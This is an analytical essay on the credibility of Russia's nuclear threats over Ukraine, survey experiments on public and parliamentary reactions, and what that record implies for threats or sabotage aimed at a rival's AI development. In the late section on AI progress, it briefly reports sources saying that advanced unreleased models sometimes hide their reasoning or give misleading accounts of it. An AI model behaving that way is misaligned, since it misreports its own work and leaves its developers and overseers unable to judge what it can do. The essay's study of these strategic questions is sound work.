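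The looser wording has created a problem for Russia, because Ukraine regularly sends large numbers of drones across the border and so repeatedly meets one of the conditions for considering a nuclear strike. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia could consider one. But Medvedev also wrote that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons, according to *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of research by the Institute for the Study of War. An adversary learns little from hearing that Russia's conditions have been met if they can be met without any response.

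Podvig goes further, concluding that nuclear weapons are "essentially unusable". He gives much of the credit to international pressure, including a declaration by the G20 group of large economies in November 2022 that the use or threat of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". Russia felt enough pressure to reply that its doctrine did not allow a broad interpretation. But Russia had also stabilised its front by the end of that year, so nobody knows whether it would have listened to India, China and the G20 if its army had been collapsing.

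### Why repeated threats lose force

Each time a Western government ignored a Russian warning and no nuclear response followed, the next warning became easier to ignore. A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose Western officials initially see a 50 percent chance that Russia means its threats. They expect Russia to act on one in five crossings of its red lines if it means them, and never if it is bluffing. They would then put the risk of a nuclear response to the first crossing at 10 percent.

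After five crossings without a response, the officials should put the chance that Russia means its threats at about 25 percent, and the risk from the next crossing at about 5 percent. After ten, those figures fall to roughly 10 and 2 percent. Russia could slow the decline by making fewer threats or by reserving them for what it cares about most. Instead, it has made threats over sanctions, ammunition, tanks, aircraft and missiles.

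Ukraine drew the same conclusion before its allies did. In August 2024 its army invaded the Russian region of Kursk and held part of it for months. Zelensky said afterwards that Ukraine had kept the plan secret because others would have said it crossed Russia's strictest red line. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged more than ten aircraft at Russian air bases, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia responded to both attacks with conventional weapons.

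By 2026 some of the states nearest to Russia regarded the threats as routine. *Krievijas kodolšantāža* (2026), an article from Latvia's nra.lv, described them as predictable and said they no longer worked.

Selection also skews this record, because Western governments chose which lines to cross and when. They started with the weapons they thought least dangerous, watched how Russia reacted, and then moved on to the next. The crossings on record are therefore the ones that officials already believed to be fairly safe, and Russia had months to get used to each. Their peaceful outcome does not show what would have happened if NATO had sent every weapon in March 2022.

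### Whether the final red line is a bluff

The calculation above assumes that all red lines are alike, but Russia may care far more about some than others. Suppose officials want to estimate the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon to avoid losing Crimea or to save its army from collapse. Russia would have tolerated tanks and F-16s whether or not it was willing to do this, so the fact that it tolerated them should not change the officials' estimate.

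Russia came closest to such a disaster in October 2022, when about 30,000 of its troops were at risk of being trapped near Kherson. Biden said that month that the world had not faced "the prospect of Armageddon" since the Cuban missile crisis. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2024 that there had been a "genuine risk" of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons, but that the West should not let Russia intimidate it. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that American intelligence agencies had at one point put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons at 50 percent if its forces near Kherson faced collapse. Williams and colleagues cite a report that Russian commanders discussed the conditions for using nuclear weapons, although Putin did not take part.

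The troops escaped across the river in November, so the situation the Americans feared most never arose. The episode therefore does not show whether Russia would have used nuclear weapons to prevent a rout or accepted one.

Western threats may also explain part of Russia's restraint. American officials warned Russia privately of "catastrophic consequences", and the United States, Britain and France reportedly said they would retaliate with conventional weapons. If those warnings influenced Putin, Russia's threats were not empty, because he might have carried them out against a less determined opponent.

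How much risk Putin would accept depends largely on what he thinks he would lose. Podvig is right that Russia could survive a withdrawal from Ukraine, but Williams and colleagues point out that Putin may not distinguish between the survival of the state and that of his own rule. A leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, could have a very high critical risk. They conclude that Russia's threats have had limited success, but that Russia could still consider using nuclear weapons if its forces were collapsing.

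### From arms to Kaliningrad in 2026

The pattern of Russian protest and Western delivery continued through 2026. In May Russian and Belarusian troops practised for nuclear war, including mock deliveries of warheads to Belarusian units, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026). In August Britain agreed to release classified data so that Ukraine could make Storm Shadow cruise missiles itself, according to Newdick's *Storm Shadow Cruise Missile Production Is Coming To Ukraine* (2026). If Ukraine succeeds, Russia will gain less by frightening foreign suppliers.

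Some Russian officials have grown more worried as Ukraine has become better able to strike Russia, and they think Putin could eventually use a tactical nuclear weapon, according to Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026). Bloomberg found no sign of preparations, and Alexander Gabuev, who directs the Carnegie Endowment's centre on Russia in Berlin, still thought the risk extremely low. In Meduza's *Kremlin says Russia doesn’t need military escalation* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov responded that Russia "simply doesn't need" to escalate because its army was advancing anyway. Unnamed officials may spread such fears on purpose, so their comments are weak evidence of what Putin intends.

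In November Russia combined nuclear threats with reassurance. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. Medvedev's article about the nuclear threshold came out the following week. Two days later, Trump's envoy Jared Kushner said Putin had assured American negotiators that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine. Russia had also combined the two in 2022, when it used milder language at international meetings than elsewhere.

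The Pentagon's policy chief criticised Ukraine's deep strikes that month on the grounds that they did not work. On 7 December Britain nevertheless promised Ukraine more Storm Shadow missiles, which *UK to provide Ukraine with 'significant' package of Storm Shadows* (Euronews, 2026) describes as a significant new supply. Earlier in the year, Russia had summoned the British and French ambassadors over a Storm Shadow strike on its territory (Zoria, *Britain just promised Ukraine more of the missiles Russia complains about*, 2026). That protest was much milder than the consequences Putin had threatened in February 2022.

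Russia's most explicit nuclear threat of the year concerned Kaliningrad, a Russian region on the Baltic Sea cut off from the rest of the country by Poland and Lithuania. In late September, several Russian embassies said that NATO was preparing to blockade it. The embassy in Ireland said Russia would be ready to use "all its arsenal, including nuclear weapons", according to ABC News' *Putin warns of using 'all weapons' in its arsenal* (2026). Putin endorsed the warning on 1 October. He said that if anyone attacked Kaliningrad or other Russian territory, the use of all Russia's weapons would "inevitably and immediately be on the agenda", according to Reuters' *Putin Says World Is Living Through a Dangerous Moment* (2026).

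NATO denied any such plan and told Russia to stop making nuclear threats. A week later it confirmed that its yearly nuclear exercise would go ahead with aircraft from 17 countries (Cook, 2026, *NATO presses ahead with 'Steadfast Noon' nuclear drill after Russia's nuclear warning*). NATO had held the exercise at about the same time each year for more than a decade, so going ahead was a refusal to change plans rather than a new challenge. In late November a Russian diplomat, Dmitry Polyansky, was still accusing NATO of rehearsing the seizure of Kaliningrad and "a direct path to nuclear war".

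This threat is easier to believe than the ones about tanks or aircraft. Kaliningrad is internationally recognised Russian territory with a naval base and nuclear-capable missiles, and Russia would have far more at stake there than NATO. But if no blockade follows, it will be hard to say that the threat prevented one, because NATO says it never planned a blockade.

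## How citizens and legislators respond to nuclear threats in experiments

In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a crisis that differ only in the threat, then compare their answers. This is a small-scale substitute for a comparison nobody can make in a real war, such as which weapons Western governments would have sent to Ukraine without Putin's threats. Random assignment also prevents selection effects from distorting the comparison as they distort the record of real crises. But respondents know the crisis is invented, so they report what they think they would support, which may differ from what they would decide in real danger.

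### A Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030

Schwartz and Horowitz asked British citizens and members of Parliament to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. Russia is trying to keep land it has just seized, and Sechser and Fuhrmann expect this kind of threat to fail.

The ambiguous version of the threat says only that Russia's radar and satellites could detect such an attack. In the explicit version, Russia will immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. The automated version adds that an AI system will launch the weapon by itself. In both the explicit and automated versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order.

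An automated threat uses the first of Ellsberg's four methods, in which the threatener binds itself irrevocably. The Soviet Union's Dead Hand system is a partial precedent. It was designed to pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it detected a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the leadership.

The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, with or without automation, 56 percent thought so. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. People also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not forbidden.

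In October 2024, 117 MPs answered similar questions:

| MPs' average answers | Ambiguous threat | Explicit threat | Explicit, automated threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

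Explicit threats therefore influenced MPs too, though much less than the public. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as is usual, the average MP still leaned towards crossing the line while putting the chance of a nuclear strike at almost 40 percent. Few governments would knowingly run such a risk over a small ally. The MPs who feared a strike may have been the ones who opposed crossing the line, or some may have given a percentage they would not have acted on.

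Automating the threat did not consistently make it more effective. In the first study, automation raised the public's estimate of the chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points, and the share strongly opposed to crossing the line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. A second public study, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to give way was no longer statistically significant.

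MPs showed the reverse pattern. Automation did not make them think nuclear use was significantly more likely, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or that they thought voters would more readily forgive them for yielding to a machine. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the sample included only 117 MPs.

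Two features of the design probably exaggerate the effect of explicit threats. Everyone read the ambiguous threat first, and the experiment randomized only which explicit threats people saw or their sequence. Respondents could see Putin's threats escalate and may have adjusted their answers to match. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which such designs gave much the same results as fully randomized ones. The confirmed order is a bigger problem because it accompanied the explicit wording and may account for much of the effect. Putin's real threats over Ukraine came with few such preparations.

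The study also had no version with an explicit conventional threat, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from nuclear weapons and how much from a clear promise to retaliate.

### Do vague threats trap the leader who makes them?

Explicit threats may convince people because a leader who makes one has more to lose by backing down. Political scientists call the public disapproval that follows a broken threat an audience cost. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argued in 2000 that even vague nuclear threats expose leaders to this disapproval. A president who hints at nuclear retaliation to deter a chemical attack might then feel forced to use nuclear weapons if the attack came. Sagan called this the commitment trap, and the American warning to Iraq in 1991 is a good example of a threat that could create one.

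Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023), whose findings Schwartz and Horowitz use in their argument, tested the idea on 1,001 American adults. In their scenario, the United States learns that North Korea is preparing a chemical attack. A fictional President Smith either reports this without making a threat, promises an "overwhelming and devastating" response that could involve any military option, or says outright that the response will be nuclear. North Korea attacks Okinawa anyway, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith then retaliates with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

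When Smith retaliated conventionally, respondents approved about as much after the vague threat as after no threat, but significantly less after an explicit promise of a nuclear response. After a vague threat, using nuclear weapons lowered Smith's approval more than holding back did. Neither threat made respondents more likely to want a nuclear strike.

Voters therefore did not demand a nuclear response, but a president who wrongly expected them to might still feel compelled to order one. A president may also worry more about looking weak to North Korea or Japan than to voters. Smith struck back in every version of the experiment, so it does not show what voters would think of a president who did nothing.

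In a follow-up experiment, Americans thought nuclear use almost as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, even though a vague threat should be less convincing if a leader can abandon it without penalty. The British public saw a large difference, probably because the two experiments used very different vague threats. Smith's clearly hinted at nuclear weapons, while the one in the Estonian scenario mentioned only radar and satellites. Most of Putin's real threats have been closer to Smith's, so making them more explicit might make less difference than the British results suggest.

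### Belief in Russian threats and support for arming Ukraine

In a large survey, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2026) asked Germans about Russia's real nuclear threats and about military support for Ukraine. Many respondents found the threats credible, and those who did were much less willing to send Ukraine modern weapons. Experiments within the survey that were meant to change how people judged the threats had little effect.

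The researchers could not assign belief at random, so people who believed the threats may have differed from the rest in other ways. Those differences could link belief to support for sending tanks even if belief had no effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 people distrust NATO. Three-quarters of them believe the threats, and support for sending tanks is 20 percent among believers and non-believers alike. Of the other 600, a quarter believe the threats, and support is 70 percent, again the same for believers and non-believers. Across all 1,000 people, support would then be 37 percent among believers and 61 percent among the rest, a gap of 24 points even though belief had no effect on support.

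Causation could also run the other way, because someone who already opposes sending tanks has a reason to call the threats serious. Researchers can adjust only for attitudes they have measured, such as trust in NATO. The German survey is therefore good evidence that belief in the threats and reluctance to arm Ukraine are correlated, but weaker evidence that one causes the other.

The failure to change people's beliefs may mean that Germans had already made up their minds about Russia's threats. If so, another warning from Moscow or reassurance from Berlin would probably change little.

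Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, researchers from Munich and Konstanz, avoided the problem by assigning the nuclear risk themselves. Their *Examining public support for Ukraine’s defense against autocratic aggression* (2026) surveyed 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy. The interviews took place between June and August 2023, according to LMU's announcement, *Study* (2026). Each person chose four times between two strategies for supporting Ukraine. The strategies varied at random in nine features, including deaths, costs, lost territory and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine.

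| Change in the strategy | Effect on the chance that people chose it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear risk of 10 percent instead of none | −9 points |
| 16,000 Ukrainian civilians killed instead of 4,000 | −10 points |
| Ukraine gives up about 16 percent of its land instead of none | −11 points |
| Russia gains influence over Ukraine's government | −11 points |
| Military and economic aid together cost 0.6 percent of GDP instead of 0.2 percent | −5 points |

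Western citizens thus cared about nuclear risk almost as much as about a large loss of Ukrainian territory, and more than about the cost of aid. But they were 22 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it gave Russia both the land and influence over the government. On average, they would rather accept a 10 percent risk of a nuclear strike on Ukraine than concede both. They might have chosen differently if the strike could have hit their own country. The experiment also presented the risk as a fact, so it shows how much nuclear danger matters to people who accept that it exists, but not whether a threat would convince them that it does.

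In a second experiment, Rudolph and colleagues showed each person one of six kinds of help for Ukraine. People thought adding tanks and fighter jets to air defences would raise the risk of a third world war but also improve Ukraine's chances, and they supported the larger package slightly more. They opposed sending NATO troops, which they considered much more dangerous.

Responses varied widely around these averages. The most pro-Western quarter of respondents rated the package with tanks and jets 5.2 on a seven-point scale, while the most anti-Western quarter rated it 2.9. Only the anti-Western group thought jets would make escalation more likely than air defences alone would. People's general view of the West is thus correlated with both their fear of escalation and their opposition to arms, the pattern that makes the German survey hard to interpret.

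Ukrainians react very differently. *At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2024) put similar choices to 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, and the Western study borrowed part of its design. *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people in the winter of 2024–25. Respondents were about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it led to a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv. When the options differed in territory or independence, deaths and nuclear risk each changed the likelihood of choosing a strategy by less than 6 points, although half of the respondents saw options with nuclear risks as high as 45 percent.

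Ukrainians tried to reduce the risk of nuclear war when both options offered the same political outcome. But they gave that risk less weight than Western citizens did, even though they would suffer the strike themselves. The formula for critical risk can explain this, since Ukrainians also have far more to lose by yielding. It suggests that Russia had a better chance of frightening Ukraine's suppliers than of frightening Ukraine itself.

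### Threats that strengthen the target's defences

A threat can gain something in the short run and still leave the target better armed. In the first British study, explicit threats made the public more likely to see Russia as dangerous and to support a significant rise in military spending, and less likely to support nuclear disarmament. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen any of these effects. Schwartz and Horowitz did not measure these reactions among MPs, so it is unclear whether MPs, who vote on defence budgets, would react the same way.

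German opinion moved in this direction after the invasion of Ukraine. In mid-2021, 14 percent of Germans favoured having nuclear weapons on German soil, but a year later 52 percent wanted to keep the American bombs there or add more, according to GPPi's *Germany is rethinking everything nuclear* (2025). The two polls used different questions, so the true change was probably smaller. *Hawks in the making?* is better evidence because it surveyed the same Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022. They had become more favourable to nuclear deterrence and much less eager for American nuclear weapons to be withdrawn.

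The invasion would probably have alarmed Europeans even without nuclear threats, so we cannot tell from these surveys how much the threats added. The change also began to fade in 2023, when German support for removing the American weapons recovered somewhat, according to War on the Rocks. In later polls, 59 percent of respondents in Germany and 63 percent in Italy opposed the weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). A country that makes nuclear threats may therefore face a hostile public abroad for a year or two, but weapons that the target buys in that time will last much longer.

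### Does public fear change policy?

SWP's *Russia's Nuclear Threats in the War against Ukraine* (2022) concluded that Russia was trying to intimidate the Western public as well as Western governments. Frightened voters could punish a leader for sending weapons, or give a reluctant leader a good excuse not to send them.

Experiments on officials suggest that public opinion can influence them. Schwartz and Horowitz cite one in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force after learning that the public favoured it. Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Responsiveness*, tested British parliamentarians and British and American government employees. Those who read that the public supported a nuclear strike in response to an Iranian chemical attack were more willing to endorse one. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on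 nuclear weapon use?* adds that all these groups found an Indian nuclear threat more credible when the Indian public strongly supported it. Neither experiment tested whether officials would give way to a threat because their own voters were afraid.

Public fear may have influenced Germany's decisions on arms for Ukraine. In March 2024, 62.8 percent of Germans opposed sending Taurus cruise missiles, while more than half supported sending ammunition, tanks or anti-aircraft missiles (University of Hamburg, 2024). These views matched government policy, but Chancellor Scholz had already been refusing to send the Taurus for months, so some voters may have been following his lead.

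British respondents in the five-country study reacted to nuclear risk at least as strongly as those in the other four countries, yet their government was the first to deliver long-range missiles to Ukraine. Public fear of nuclear war therefore cannot by itself explain why Germany withheld such missiles and Britain did not.

The main reason Americans gave for approving of Biden's response to the war in Ukraine was that military aid had strengthened Ukraine. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Support Biden's Ukraine Response* argued that his caution about nuclear war had also earned public support. American officials openly cited their own fear of a wider war, but there is much less evidence that they held back because voters were afraid.

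## What the record implies for nuclear threats against AI development

No government has openly made a nuclear threat to stop a rival's AI development, so no crisis or experiment shows directly how such a threat would work. The best-known proposal for coercing a rival over AI relies on sabotage instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that as one state approached superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, rival states would threaten to sabotage the project rather than risk permanent domination. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and urges governments to turn it into a stable form of deterrence.

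### Sabotage, air strikes and nuclear risk

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the steps in MAIM, which run from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to "broader hostilities" that threaten other assets. Nuclear attack is not on the list, though broader hostilities between nuclear powers could lead to one. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that introduced the proposal, the American threat against a Chinese project is a cyberattack on its data centres, where AI models are trained.

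Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. Sabotage can wreck a project even if the other government refuses to give way, just as Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. The record of nuclear threats is therefore poor evidence about how much damage sabotage would do, but better evidence about whether a government would stop a project when warned and whether fear of nuclear war would deter the saboteur.

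The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer to bringing nuclear weapons into the argument. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an international ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models. He argued that if a country outside the agreement built a dangerous data centre, the countries in it should destroy the centre by air strike, and that those with nuclear weapons should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange". Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant carrying out a conventional strike even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation, and that the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made sense.

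Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a similar position in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would accept limited military action to enforce a ban, or even war if the other side escalated. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* includes nuclear attacks among the ways China could stop an American project. China could use tactical nuclear weapons against AI facilities. It could also explode nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across the country and might set AI development back by years. Delaney ranks these options as the least likely and does not recommend them.

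None of these writers advocates a nuclear attack, or the threat of one, to stop AI development. Nuclear weapons matter to their proposals mainly because the state under attack might use them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. According to Delaney, China apparently cannot fire long-range missiles at the United States in a way that Americans would recognise as non-nuclear.

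Threats to defend the homeland are the easiest to believe, which would help the government defending its data centres. But Pakistan's nuclear threats did not prevent Indian air strikes in 2019 and 2025. A saboteur might likewise judge that its rival would not start a nuclear war over a few damaged buildings.

### Deterrence or compellence?

An order to stop training advanced models would be compellence, because the work is already under way. A warning not to cross some threshold would be deterrence, but only if the threatening state can see the target approaching it. If that state finds out only after the target has crossed, it must demand that the target go back, as Kennedy did over Cuba.

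| Demand | Type | What the threatener would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training advanced models | Compellence | Whether large groups of computers are idle or doing other work |
| Do not let AI systems do AI research on their own | Deterrence, until they start | How much of the research people still direct |
| Admit inspectors to data centres | Compellence | Whether the inspectors have been to every site |
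| Do not exceed a set amount of computing power | Deterrence below the limit, compellence above it | Chip supplies, buildings and electricity use |
| Do not use AI to disable our nuclear forces | Deterrence | Preparations for an attack that may come without warning |

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the second of these demands as a red line. They call fully autonomous AI research an "intelligence recursion" because each generation of AI would design the next. They distinguish this from present research, in which AI assists people. MIRI replies that AI's contribution will grow smoothly, so there may be no particular day when the line is crossed. It also thinks a red line at recursion would leave almost no margin for error, and prefers limits on advanced chip production or on the concentration of computing power.

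Those limits would be easier to monitor, but the leading states already have large data centres. A limit low enough to be safe might require them to switch off existing ones, which would be compellence. The leaders have often already passed the most visible thresholds, and those still ahead are hard to see.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because the threatening state would need information from the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Until then, it would have to threaten things it could already see, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. The threatened state would probably regard that as blackmail and resist it.

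### What AI progress resembles

| | Massed invasion | Limited air strike | Arms deliveries to Ukraine | AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the threatener see it? | Yes, usually in advance | Yes, once it happens | Mostly, because donors announce them | It can see buildings more easily than abilities |
| Is there a clear moment of crossing? | Yes | Yes | Yes, for each new weapon | Perhaps not |
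| How much does one step harm the threatener? | It may lose its independence | Usually little | Usually little | Little at first, perhaps a great deal at the end |
| What happened after nuclear threats? | NATO never faced one, for uncertain reasons | India struck anyway | Deliveries continued, some of them late | No government has openly tried one |

AI progress most resembles the arms deliveries, because a government can advance by steps that are each too small to justify a nuclear war. But much less of it is public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both American companies have models far more powerful than those they have released. One of Anthropic's mathematicians used an unreleased version of its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.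 A rival government that relied on public information would have learned of this ability only when the company presented the proof.

Staff at both companies are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did that, foreign governments could no longer learn much about their progress from product releases. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it. Even the companies may therefore misjudge what their models can do.

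This secrecy has limits. If more than two dozen people will talk to a reporter, a foreign intelligence service can probably learn much more, but it would still have to decide what the information meant. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute compares this problem with the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949. British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive material from the explosion, but some senior American officials still doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The first superintelligence is unlikely to leave such clear physical evidence.

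The comparison with arms deliveries may not hold for the last steps toward superintelligence. Western weapons for Ukraine never threatened to leave Russia unable to respond. If an intelligence recursion led quickly to superintelligence, a government that had tolerated every earlier step might have little time to react to the last one. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the process to take months or years, but cite a critic, David Abecassis, who thinks it could take days or weeks.

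### When survival is at stake

The best argument for a nuclear threat against AI development is that a rival's superintelligence might end the threatening state's independence. If a government expected this, its threat would resemble self-defence, and even Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats are much more credible in self-defence.

Critical risk depends heavily on what each side believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both sides value the present situation at 0, the loss of independence at −500 and nuclear war at −1,000, and that the leader in AI would gain 50 from completing its project. A threatener that is certain it would lose its independence by yielding has a critical risk of 500/1,000, or 50 percent. If the leader would lose only that expected gain by stopping, its critical risk is 50/1,050, or about 5 percent.

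| What each side believes | Threatener's critical risk | Leader's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| The threatener is certain to lose its independence if it yields; the leader would lose only the gain | 50% | 5% |
| The threatener sees a 10 percent chance of losing its independence; the leader would lose only the gain | 5% | 5% |
| Each side is certain to lose its independence if it yields | 50% | 52% |
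| The threatener is certain; the leader sees a 10 percent chance of losing its independence if it stops | 50% | 10% |

In the first row the threatener can hold out much longer, and the leader should stop. In the second, doubt about the danger has removed the threatener's advantage. The third is the most dangerous, because both sides would accept roughly an even chance of nuclear war before giving way. A leader could easily hold the belief in that row. If it thinks pausing would let a rival finish first, stopping looks as dangerous to it as the leader's success looks to the threatener.

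The last row shows the possible effect of a believable promise of mutual restraint. If the threatener also stops, and the leader can check this, the leader has much less to fear from stopping. Delaney similarly says that China would probably have to limit its own AI development to get the United States to slow down. On these numbers, such a promise would do more to change the leader's decision than a stronger threat would.

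Two proposals from researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, would also reduce what each side expects to lose. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to deter conflict through resilience. A state that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to risk war to prevent it.

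Even in the first row, nuclear war is worse for the threatener than losing its independence, so it could credibly threaten to risk war but not to start one. But if its leaders believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, yielding would be at least as bad for them as nuclear war, and the formula would give a critical risk of 100 percent or more. Yudkowsky's article reflects this reasoning when it ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange.

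A leader who also believed that finishing the AI project would be fatal to their own side would not need to be threatened. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that governments which understood the danger would want a ban. A threat is needed only against a government that disagrees, and that government would have to believe that the threatener was sincere. Both sides can see the danger when an invading army approaches a capital, but a threat against AI development would rest on a forecast that the target rejects.

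Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will work by multiplying the probabilities of three steps. China must come to expect a unilateral American superintelligence to disempower it (about 70 percent), China must then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack (about 60 percent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent). The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These probabilities are personal judgements, and lowering each by 10 points would reduce the result to 15 percent, while raising each by 10 points would increase it to 39 percent. The estimate mostly concerns non-nuclear attacks, so the chance that an explicit nuclear threat would work could be quite different.

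### The critics and the replies

Wildeford and Delaney argue that gradual AI progress gives China no obvious point at which to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion is a useful red line and that deterrence does not need a precise one. They give the example of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as the American power grid. Generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive attack could bring nuclear retaliation, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be.

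Their example shows that a vague threat can coexist with restraint, but not that the threat caused the restraint. A blackout is also easy to notice, as an invasion of West Germany would have been. With AI, both the response and the event that triggers it could be unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continuing talks and small acts of sabotage to clarify what would trigger a response. That might work for sabotage, where a mistake could mean the loss of a data centre, but it would be a reckless way to establish when a nuclear threat applies.

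A second dispute is about whether governments will believe that superintelligence threatens them. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that the current kind of AI model can become superintelligent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts understand the danger and that Chinese analysts are probably just as alert. They add that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI or prepare cyberattacks against it. This is probably right, because a government can justify both even if it thinks the danger unlikely. Nuclear brinkmanship requires much more conviction, as the fall from 50 to 5 percent in the example shows.

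On visibility, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that advanced AI needs data centres too large and too hot to hide underground easily. Poor security at most AI companies also helps foreign spies. They hope governments will later agree to inspections and tracking the location of chips. Wildeford and Delaney answer that developers could spread training across many sites or build hidden ones. For now, the physical evidence favours Hendrycks and Khoja. But satellite images that reveal a data centre don't show whether the computers inside are serving customers or designing a better AI.

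The most serious objection is that sabotage may not stop progress. MIRI explains that developers can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy. It adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises on superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but did not halt it.

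Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, add that obeying the threat would be about as bad for a state as suffering the attack, since either way it would lose its AI programme. It might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. Threats could push a rival towards safer methods of research and make it spend money on protection, and a rival that ignored them would reveal its intentions. This is a good defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but the objection still stands if one uninterrupted project is enough for permanent domination.

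MIRI expects a threatener in this position to move from attacking the AI project to punishing the country behind it. Such punishment could make defiance worse for that country than compliance, and nuclear weapons are the most extreme means of inflicting it. But a threatener whose sabotage had failed to stop the project would be trying to compel a determined nuclear power that had already accepted the danger. Downes and Glaser would not expect the threat to change such a target's mind merely because it was nuclear.

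The threatener also has less resolve if winning would only delay the rival. In the first row of the example, winning meant that the rival never built superintelligence. If stopping the current project would only halve the chance that the rival eventually succeeded, the threatener should value that victory at −250 instead of 0. Its critical risk would then fall from 50 percent to (−250 + 500) / (−250 + 1,000), or 33 percent.

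### Has a nuclear threat ever stopped a technology programme?

No nuclear threat has clearly ended a rival's technology programme. But governments have hardly ever made one for that purpose, so the lack of successes is weaker evidence than it sounds.

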